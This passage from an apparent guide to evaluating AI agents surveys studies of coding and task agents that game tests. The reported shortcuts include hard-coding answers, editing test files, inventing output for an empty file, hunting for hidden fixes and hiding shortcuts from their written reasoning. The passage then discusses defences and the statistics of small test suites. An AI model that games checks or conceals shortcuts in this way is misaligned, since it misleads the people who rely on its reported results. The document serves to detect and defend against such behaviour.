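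*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same six researchers, found exploitable tests in 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%. The larger total counts some tasks twice because they appear in more than one benchmark. Both figures show how many tests have a weakness that current models can find, but not how often models exploit one without being asked.

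In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested three coding agents without that encouragement. They gave the agents 154 hard programming problems and left the test cases and testing program in the working folder, where the agents could read and edit them. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 wrote answers to particular tests into its program 0.7% of the time, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so 2.1% of the time. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, but it altered a test file on one problem.

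The other nine problems had faulty tests, which either contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several right answers. In one, any positive whole number was a valid answer, but the test accepted only 20250126. On these nine problems, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast suggests that tests that reject honest solutions can encourage models to game them.

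For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. A model could therefore pass only by taking a shortcut. With one expected answer changed per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve large software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short programming puzzles. The 76% doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 games a sound test, which can be passed honestly.

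Models also game tests outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings built for testing models, five of which involve no coding. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one made by a colleague. In another, a customer-service agent has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measured how much more often the agent left out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one.

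The setting closest to the bookkeeper's work is a data-entry job with an empty task file. The grader only checks that the answer is in the right format, and the model has this information. The model games the test if it makes up an answer without mentioning that the file is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, summarised an article that didn't exist. The bookkeeper can build a similar case from an email with a blank attachment, where any amount the agent enters must be invented.

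All the models in that study gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. The study also tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The models it covered are no longer current.

One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after such training, and the average rate of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. Thaman found a larger difference between two models with the same initial training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training relied on reinforcement learning, gamed 13.9% of its tasks, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole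 difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 13 models Thaman tested, at 0%.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured something broader. Their agents had to build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. If *v* is the pass rate on the visible tests and *h* the pass rate on the hidden ones, then

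gap = *v* − *h*.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. All scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two scores averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The gap that one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

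Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they also report that deliberate tricks were rare. In most cases, the agent's work was honest but incomplete. Its features worked separately but failed together, and the visible tests were too weak to catch this. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped results couldn't use columns from the part that joined tables.

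The clearest trick involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Codex ran every visible test through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the table version because it had the higher visible score. A bookkeeper who tries 20 versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one with the highest score can make the same mistake.

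Careful supervision doesn't remove the gap either. Claude Opus 4.6 had written another compiler under continuous human supervision, with a standard collection of over 900 test programs as its target. That compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The standard collection contained only valid programs, so it had never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

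### What newer tests show

More recent models still game tests, but how often they do so varies widely by model and task. *BAITBENCH* (August 2026) reported that seven leading agents gamed 57.1% of their runs on invented data-analysis tasks. The rate is high partly because the researchers planted a shortcut in each task, but the agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that at least one agent gamed the test on five tasks, but none did on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances of gaming per run and Kimi K3 averaged 0.8, while two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1. GLM and Kimi nearly always gamed the test by looking up the failed test questions, writing training examples to cover them and running the test again. A person does much the same by pasting failed cases and their answers into an agent's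 instructions and reporting the improved score.

In November 2026, Gui tested nine models on 20 hard tasks from three large software projects (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026). Each task had a known fix in a later version of the project. Gui cut off the network and removed every trace of the later versions, so the models couldn't find the fix. Eight of the nine, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, looked for it anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 made only one search that matched Gui's definition of looking for the fix, and that search was a sensible step in its task. Gui didn't test any GPT models.

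Gui's count may overstate how often the models were trying to cheat, because it includes commands that list system folders, which can be part of ordinary troubleshooting. In some transcripts, though, the models were almost certainly trying to cheat. One model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere on the machine. Another searched for the published fix, failed to find it and then worked out its own solution.

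### Why the written reasoning may not reveal a shortcut

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, though they may not admit there to gaming a test. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the gamed runs contained an explicit rationale, but the models often presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. For instance, the agent that submitted an empty file described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints", which a search for words such as "cheat" would have missed.

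Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

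Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gives this result as an example of why.

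An agent's reasoning is still useful evidence when it is available. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for gaming in transcripts, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of the gamed runs from full transcripts, but only 44% when it could see just the agent's actions and their results. The bookkeeper can use both the reasoning and the actions, and a program can check some of the actions. For example, it can flag a run in which the agent entered an amount without opening the attachment that contained it, since the amount came from somewhere else.

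### Repairing the suite

When the bookkeeper suspects that some passes are worthless, the repair has five steps:

1. Read the transcripts of some passes, starting with unusually short ones and cases that have suddenly begun to pass.
2. Decide which of the four events took place.
3. Fix the check if it accepts wrong work or rejects right work. Fix the environment if the model could reach something it shouldn't.
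4. Add a case that the shortcut fails.
5. Rerun the reference solutions and regrade earlier honest passes, to make sure that right work still passes.

Short transcripts are a good place to start looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut often takes fewer steps. One of Thaman's tasks took about eight tool calls to do honestly, but OpenAI's o3 found the grader's list of answers in a neighbouring folder and copied it in two calls.

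Suppose the firm's owner now wants the bookkeeper to review invoices before they go into the ledger if they have changed bank details, a total that doesn't add up, or an amount above the owner's limit. The agent gets a new tool for flagging invoices. The bookkeeper saves ten invoices that need review as test cases, and a case passes if the agent flags the invoice and doesn't change the ledger. The current agent passes eight cases, and a cheaper model passes all ten.

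The cheaper model's transcripts are suspiciously short. It flags every invoice without ever opening the attachments, so in daily work the bookkeeper would still have to check them all. The model hasn't tampered with the grading or seen the stored answers, and it may just be very cautious. It passes because the check is weak and the test has no similar invoices that shouldn't be flagged.

The bookkeeper makes two repairs. Each flag must now include a reason from a list of three, and the reason must match the fault in the invoice. Each faulty invoice also gets a clean counterpart that the agent should enter in the ledger. The bookkeeper then grades both models alongside three imaginary agents that do the same thing every time. With invented results, the scores might be:

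| Agent | Old check, 10 faulty invoices | New check, 10 faulty invoices | 10 clean invoices | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters every invoice | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Flags every invoice for "bank details" | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheaper model | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Current agent | 8 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

On the old cases, the cheaper model did no better than an agent that flags every invoice. The last column is the most useful because an agent that gives the same response to both invoices in a pair can't be right on both.

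The bookkeeper's reference solutions all pass the new check. A colleague then writes a second set without seeing the stored answers, and one of them fails. The colleague flagged an invoice both for a wrong total and for exceeding the owner's limit, but the stored answer lists only the wrong total. The bookkeeper now stores the full set of faults for each invoice and requires the agent to name exactly that set. If the check accepted any flag that included the stored reason, a model could pass by giving all three reasons every time.

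### Defences and their limits

Held-out cases are the standard defence against a model, or a person, fitting the work to the visible cases, but EVILGENIE shows that they don't detect gaming reliably. Gabor and colleagues hid up to ten test cases per problem. On the problems with sound tests, seven of Claude Code's solutions passed the visible tests by hard-coding answers or using a rule of thumb that didn't solve the general problem. The hidden tests missed three of the seven and wrongly flagged two legitimate solutions.

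A judge model that read the final program did better, and combining it with the hidden tests improved results only slightly. A third detector, which looked for edits to the test files, also raised false alarms. Gemini CLI sometimes deleted those files *after* passing, probably because it had been trained to tidy up. People reviewed the flagged solutions but only a sample of the rest, so a trick that escaped all three detectors could have gone unnoticed.

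Held-out cases also lose their value if the bookkeeper keeps using them to choose between versions. In an earlier study included with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues let agents repeatedly edit programs for graphics chips to make them faster. The share of tasks with an improved visible score exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26 percentage points after 10 rounds and by 58 points after 100. The bookkeeper's separate random sample therefore matters more the longer the tuning goes on.

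If the bookkeeper generates a new invoice for each trial, an agent can't pass by repeating a memorised answer of 1,240 euros. But new inputs from the same source can have the same bias as the old ones. The three rule-of-thumb solutions that passed the hidden tests did so because the visible and hidden cases came from the same unbalanced collection. If every faulty invoice the bookkeeper generates is for more than 5,000 euros, a model can pass by looking only at the amount.

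An isolated environment removes things the agent could exploit, such as answer files, later versions and network access. Thaman found that simple measures of this kind cut the rate of gaming by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without reducing the agents' success at the tasks. When Thaman removed the folder with the grader's answers, o3 did the job without cheating. But Gui found that many models keep searching even when there is nothing to find. An environment that is too bare can also lack something the real job needs, such as the supplier's earlier emails.

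The grader and its stored answers should be out of the model's reach. Bercovich's guideline for benchmark authors recommends adding the tests only after the agent has finished. The bookkeeper can likewise wait until the agent has stopped, copy the ledger and grade the copy from an account the agent can't use. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Giving the models read-only access restored those scores and stopped them from editing the tests, though they could still write special answers for particular tests. None of these measures fixes a check that is too weak to reject wrong work.

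The easiest defence is to run a baseline that submits an empty answer. Together with the agents that always enter or always flag, it reveals a one-sided set of cases within minutes, but it can't detect a shortcut that varies with the input.

Another approach is to plant a trap. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds hidden solutions and readable tests to 89 existing tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. The bookkeeper could leave a file of wrong "answers" in the agent's folder. If one of those amounts turned up in the ledger, the agent would have copied it. A trap only detects cheating that uses the planted material.

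Any defence has to cover the whole run. *BenchShield* (2026) found that agents tend to do legitimate work first and exploit a weakness later. Inspecting only the environment at the start and the answer at the end misses such exploits, so the tester also needs a record of what the agent did in between.

Asking a model not to cheat has mixed results. On the programming puzzles in ImpossibleBench, strict instructions to stop and report a faulty test cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. In BAITBENCH, instructions that stressed valid results lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues had models review their own work for gaming whenever the visible score improved. The share where only the visible score improved fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one set of tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

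Letting the model stop and ask for human help can work better. When ImpossibleBench gave models this option on the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The bookkeeper's agent has a similar option in its flagging tool. Like any other instruction, a warning or an option to stop belongs in the test only if the agent will also have it at work.

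### Whether patching ever ends

Blocking one shortcut can lead to another. When the bookkeeper required a reason, the next shortcut was to give all three reasons. Zhong, Segal and colleagues studied this process by automating it with three agents. A *hacker* tries to pass without doing the task. A *fixer* changes the check to block the trick. A *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the fixer's change stays only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

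They first tried it on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips and all the tasks in the study share one checker. Before the repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 76% of the time when told to cheat. By the eighth round, its success rate had fallen to zero, where it stayed. The success rate of attacks based on published tricks also fell, from 62% to zero. The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so a cheaper, weaker model can help protect a test against a stronger one. The hacker did have the advantage of being able to read the checker's code.

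But the repaired checker also rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard method shown in the task's instructions, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. After the researchers relaxed two rules, the checker accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked every attack. This is a strong reason to keep several reference solutions that reach the right result in different ways.

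Progress wasn't steady either. With the over-strict rules relaxed at every stage, Gemini's cheating success rate fell from 76% to 2% after two rounds, rose to 61% after five and reached 0% after eight. The hacker was still finding new tricks when the run ended after 14 rounds. The 0% result therefore applies only to the attacks the researchers tried, and a stronger model might find others.

The same method was much less effective on Terminal-Bench, where each task has its own tests. Across 77 tasks, Gemini's success rate at cheating fell from 39% to 17%, and the success rate of published tricks fell from 50% to 39%. The checks also accepted fewer honest attempts, 65% instead of 76%. In a task that required debugging a statistical program, the fixer blocked a trick by comparing the program's intermediate calculations with a reference, but this also rejected honest solutions that changed the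 calculation for good reasons. For some tasks, no better check is possible within the test environment. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which leaves the same result as an ordinary deletion.

Adding visible tests doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for one database program, but it grew by 25 points for the compiler task because the agent struggled to satisfy the larger set of tests.

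Patching seems to work best when many cases share one checker and the right result is precisely defined. The invoice-flagging cases nearly meet both conditions. With three possible reasons, an agent can flag an invoice in seven ways (2³ − 1), enter it or do nothing, which makes nine fixed strategies. An agent that always uses any one of these fails the paired cases. A model could still rely on a superficial cue, such as the length of the email, unless the two invoices in each pair are closely matched. Messages to suppliers can vary far more, so no list of shortcuts would be complete, and the bookkeeper has to keep reading a sample of the messages that pass.

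## How much a pass rate on a few dozen cases can tell you

In a comment on the post *personal evaluation of llms through chess*, lauriewired promised a dashboard showing that a model "passes 92% of this subcategory of test". Suppose the bookkeeper picks 50 clear invoices at random from last quarter and an agent enters 46 of them correctly. The dashboard would show 92%, but a different 50 invoices could easily have given 88% or 96%.

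A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the figure might be. If a share *p* of *n* cases pass, the *Wilson interval* is

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. For 46 passes out of 50, that comes to (0.958 ± 0.084)/1.077, or 81% to 97%. At the bottom of this range, the agent gets almost one invoice in five wrong. At the top, it gets about one in thirty wrong.

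The interval narrows slowly as the number of cases grows:

| Result | Pass rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 23 of 25 | 92% | 75% to 98% |
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| 184 of 200 | 92% | 87% to 95% |
| 460 of 500 | 92% | 89% to 94% |

Many people use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Miller (2024) recommends it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for benchmarks with many questions. For 46 out of 50, it gives 84.5% to 99.5%, which is too high at both ends. If the agent passes all 50, the simple formula gives 100% to 100%, which implies there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval is 93% to 100%.

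In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such formulas on simulated results with known true pass rates. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, calculated by treating every pass rate as equally likely at first and then updating on the results. For 46 passes out of 50, the Bayesian interval is also 81% to 97%.

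### Which invoices the interval describes

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and the interval estimates the pass rate across that pool. The bookkeeper's pool is last quarter's clear invoices, so the range of 81% to 97% estimates how often this agent would enter those invoices correctly. It applies to next quarter only if the suppliers and their invoices stay much the same.

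If the bookkeeper had picked the 50 invoices by hand, the formula would still give 81% to 97%, but that range wouldn't describe any larger pool of invoices. Cases picked for being typical may leave out the odd ones, and a list of past failures makes an agent look worse than it is. The interval is also calculated as if every verdict were correct, so it doesn't account for a judge model's errors.

Sometimes the goal is only to measure performance on the cases in the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. A regression suite is another example when the bookkeeper only wants to know whether the agent still handles those particular invoices. Uncertainty then comes only from variation between trials, not from the choice of cases.

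The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 50 invoices include five from each of ten suppliers. The agent gets every invoice right for nine suppliers and every invoice wrong for the tenth, perhaps because it can't read that supplier's layout. The results depend entirely on the supplier, so the test amounts to 9 passes out of 10, which gives an interval of 60% to 98%. Treating it as 45 passes out of 50 gives 79% to 96%, which is too narrow. Miller found a similar effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin of error.

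### Variation between cases and between trials

Some invoices are harder than others, and an agent can also get different results on the same invoice. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, so its low scores came from the difficulty of the task rather than bad luck.

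In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores varied between runs on 500 software tasks. They ran each combination of three open models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times. Within each combination, the highest and lowest overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores on a test with 50 similar tasks would vary about three times as much, because random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

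Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. In one example, two runs of the same model began with identical text, until one wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

The results varied even though both runs used temperature 0, which in theory should make a model repeat itself exactly. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at 0. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to get steadier scores. The bookkeeper should test at the temperature the agent will use at work.

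Running more trials does make the score steadier, but only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a pass rate into two parts. Let *B* be the variance between the cases' own success rates, and *W* the average variance between trials of the same case. With *n* cases and *K* trials of each,

variance of the pass rate = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

More trials shrink only the second part, while more cases shrink both. In Miller's worked example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes *B* = 1/12 and *W* = 1/6. The margins of error are then roughly:

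| Cases | Trials of each | Total trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±14 points |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | ±9 points |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | ±8 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ±6 points |

The bookkeeper would learn more about the whole pool from one trial on each of 300 invoices than from even unlimited trials on 50. Unlimited trials would show exactly how the agent does on those 50, but they might be easier or harder than the rest of the invoices.

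Repeated trials on the same case also shouldn't count as new cases. If the agent runs ten times on each of the 50 invoices and passes 460 of the 500 trials, the formula for 500 cases gives an interval of 89% to 94%. But if the agent always passes the same 46 invoices and always fails the other four, the extra trials add no information about the pool, and the interval should still be 81% to 97%.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

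Repeated trials are the only way to find out how consistent an agent is. Two measures describe this:

- *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds.
- *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* trials succeed.

If an agent passes a case 75% of the time and the trials are independent, then for three trials

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%, and

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that must be right every time. A bookkeeper who asks for three drafts of a letter and sends the best one needs only one good draft, but an agent that enters the same supplier's invoice every month has to get it right each time.

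To estimate these measures from real results, the tester needs at least *k* trials of each case. Suppose the agent passes a case in six of eight trials. There are 56 ways to choose three of those eight trials, and 20 of them contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that case is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the observed pass rate of 75% would give 42%, but that method makes an agent look too consistent on average. The tester then averages the estimates for all the cases.

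An average pass rate isn't enough to calculate either measure for a whole set of cases. An agent that averages 75% might pass each case three times out of four, or it might always pass three quarters of the cases and never pass the rest, which would make pass@3 and pass^3 both 75%. Real agents fall in between. DeepSWE-preview, run with the second agent program, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%.

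### Comparing two models on the same cases

The bookkeeper now tries a new model on the same 50 invoices. It passes 46, and the current model passes 43. Their separate intervals, 81% to 97% and 74% to 93%, overlap a lot, but comparing those intervals wastes information. Both models had the same invoices, so the bookkeeper can compare them case by case:

| | Current model passed | Current model failed |
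|---|---|---|
| **New model passed** | 41 | 5 |
| **New model failed** | 2 | 2 |

The 43 cases on which the models agree don't favour either one. The comparison depends on the other seven, which the new model won by five to two. If the models were equally good, each of those seven cases would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to two, in either direction, is

2 × (21 + 7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 58/128 ≈ 0.45.

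Statisticians call this number the *p-value*, and by convention they look for a value below 0.05. A p-value of 0.45 means that equally good models would produce a split like this almost half the time. It doesn't show that the models are equally good. By Miller's formula for paired results, the new model's true advantage could be anywhere from about −4 to +16 percentage points.

Two runs of the same model can differ by this much. If the current model has an even chance of passing on each of ten of the 50 invoices, two runs will give different results on about five of them. Max Bittker, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI, told Luu how easy it is to be amazed by a new model and then find that the old one was still running. The bookkeeper can guard against this by running the current model twice to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed.

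Miller also gives a formula for the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect. Let *D* be the variance, from case to case, of the difference between the two models' success rates, and let *W*₁ and *W*₂ be the variances between trials for each model. Then

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √[ (*D* + *W*₁/*K* + *W*₂/*K*) / *n* ].

A test of this size would find a real gap 80% of the time, and would report a gap between equally good models 5% of the time. With Miller's example values (*D* = 1/9, and 1/6 for each of the others), 50 cases with one trial each can detect a gap of 26 points. With ten trials each, they can detect a gap of 15 points. Detecting a gap of three points would take about 969 cases even if the models' results never varied between trials. The bookkeeper's two models pass most of the invoices, so their results have less room to vary, and one trial of each invoice is enough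 to detect a gap of about 15 points.

Repeated trials help more in a comparison than in estimating one model's pass rate. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the variation between cases cancels out when the results are paired by case. Wang studied a wide range of tests and model pairs and found that variation between trials usually made up most of what remained. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for a clear result if the tester ignores the pairing and runs each problem once. Either pairing the results or averaging over many trials reduces that to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

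Running the same cases repeatedly helps most when the two systems being compared are nearly the same. For two models trained separately from the same starting point, Wang found that the choice of questions added only a sixth as much error as the variation between trials. A bookkeeper who has changed one sentence in the agent's instructions can therefore learn a lot by running the same 50 invoices several times. For two unrelated models, adding new invoices matters more than repeating the old ones.

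### Small subsets of public benchmarks

Researchers have also studied small tests because large benchmarks are expensive to run. A *micro-benchmark* is a small selection of questions from a public benchmark, meant to predict how models would score on the full benchmark. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used the published results of several hundred models on four benchmarks to check how often such selections put two models in the right order.

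Ten randomly chosen questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ranked two models correctly at least 80% of the time only if the models' scores on the full benchmark were at least 20 points apart. Ten questions chosen by tinyBenchmarks, which selects questions to represent groups of similar ones, reduced that gap to 12.5 points. On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 16 points with 10 questions, 4 points with 100 and 1 point with 1,000.

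Anchor Points, the best method for very small sets of questions, could reliably rank models about four points apart with only ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With around 250 questions, random selection was about as good as the more elaborate methods on the three larger benchmarks, and all the methods could rank models two points apart.

Whether a few dozen cases are enough to rank models depends on how close the models are. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models of about the same size on MMLU-Pro. In 51% of the pairs, the models were at most five points apart, too close for any selection of 25 questions to rank reliably. Even with 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs could not be ranked reliably. Small selections identified the top model more reliably, because it was well ahead of most of the others.

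These figures look much better than Miller's because the standard is lower. Yauney and colleagues ask only that the better model usually score higher, while Miller's formula also requires a lead too large to attribute to chance. On the bookkeeper's 50 invoices, a true advantage of about six points would put the better model ahead roughly 80% of the time, but a clear result requires about 15 points. The lower standard is reasonable for someone who has to pick one of two models and loses little by picking the wrong one.

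Unlike a micro-evaluation, a micro-benchmark has a full version to check it against, and methods such as Anchor Points use many other models' answers to choose its questions. The bookkeeper has no full version and no answers from other models, so random selection is the natural choice. The two kinds of test also measure different things, so ten well-chosen questions might predict a model's MMLU-Pro score almost perfectly without showing whether it can read Halden Paper's invoices.

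### Many runs on few tasks

Luu's 2026 measurements show what can go wrong when someone runs many trials on only a few tasks. Colleagues had recommended "caveman mode", which makes a coding agent write very tersely to save money. Luu tested it with GPT-5.5 on three tasks. Two were to make a program run faster, and the third was to write a program that plays a board game.

On the first task, caveman mode looked excellent after two runs, at an average cost of $12.45 against $40.38. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21, so the saving had fallen from 69% to 26%. The quality of the work also seemed slightly better. The other two tasks reversed that last finding. Luu had an agent calculate how likely it was that caveman mode was really better on each task:

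| Task | Chance that caveman mode gives better results | Chance that it costs less |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the first program | 96% | 99.9% |
| Speed up the second program | 17% | 99.9% |
| Write a game-playing program | 4% | 79% |

Someone who had tested only the first task would have had 50 runs supporting the wrong general conclusion. Those runs were enough to answer the question for that task, but Luu had only three cases for judging coding tasks in general. After trying more models and settings, Luu found both gains and losses and decided that caveman mode wasn't worth using.

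Luu says a few tasks decide the order of the best models even on DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu compares two models' DeepSWE results task by task. GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54%. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks, Opus did better on 22, and they tied on 34.

For this pair, Luu's earlier claim that swapping a few tasks would put Opus ahead looks too strong. The models scored differently on 79 tasks, well over half. Replacing a task that GPT-5.5 always passed and Opus always failed with one that had the opposite result would narrow the gap by two tasks, so closing a gap of 13 points would take at least seven or eight such swaps. The 57 to 22 split on those 79 tasks has a p-value of about 0.0001, so luck is a poor explanation. The claim is more convincing for models with nearly equal scores.

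Luu's stronger objection is to the choice of tasks. Only four of the 79 tasks that separated the models were in Rust, which Luu often uses coding agents to write, and only one of those four resembled anything Luu had done in the past year. GPT-5.5 really was better at DeepSWE's tasks, but that result is of little use to someone whose work is different.

A judge model adds more variation. On another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, Luu had the same judge grade each finished piece of work ten more times. The new verdicts differed from the official ones 23% of the time.

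### Whether to switch models on 50 invoices

The bookkeeper can't be confident from a score of 46 to 43 that the new model is better, but the score is some evidence that it is. Bowyer and colleagues note that Bayesian methods can give the probability that one model beats another. If the bookkeeper starts with no preference and treats the seven disagreements as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the five-to-two split in the new model's favor means an 86% chance that it is better on invoices like these. If the two models cost the same and switching took no effort, that would be reason enough to switch.

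But switching would require the bookkeeper to retest the agent's instructions with the new model and measure the judge's error rates again. The bookkeeper therefore keeps the current model for now and plans a larger test. If the new model's true advantage is six points, as in the first test, the larger test would need about 300 invoices to have an 80% chance of confirming it. That is practical for invoices because a program can check the results against the right answers already in the ledger. It would be much harder for the messages to suppliers, which someone has to read.

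The bookkeeper should decide on the number of invoices in advance and use new ones. Adding ten cases at a time and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 makes it more likely that one model will look better by chance. The same problem arises when a dashboard compares models on many subcategories. If two models are equally good, comparing them on 20 separate subcategories has a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

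Fifty cases are enough when the gap is wide. The lead that the new model needs depends on how often the two models disagree:

| Cases on which the models disagree | Smallest split with a p-value below 0.05 | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – |
| 7 | 7 to 0 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 |

If the current model had passed only 36 invoices, with 12 that only the new model passed and 2 that only the current model passed, the p-value would be about 0.01. The bookkeeper could then switch without a larger test, as long as the new model's mistakes were acceptable.

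A small number of trials can also confirm that a fix worked. The agent passed the credit note case in one of ten trials before the bookkeeper added a rule about credit notes, and in all ten afterward. If the rule had made no difference, a gap this large would occur about once in 8,000 such comparisons. Twenty trials are plenty to detect so large an effect, but they show only that the agent can now handle that one credit note.

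Finding a particular fault takes even less evidence. If the agent enters an invoice in dollars instead of euros, that one failure proves the mistake can happen, and the transcript may show why. The new model's four failures on 50 invoices may therefore be more useful to the bookkeeper than its 92% pass rate.

Fifty cases are much weaker evidence that a fault is absent than that it is present. An agent that gets 6% of amounts wrong has about a 5% chance of getting all 50 right. At 400 invoices a quarter, that agent would enter about 24 wrong amounts.
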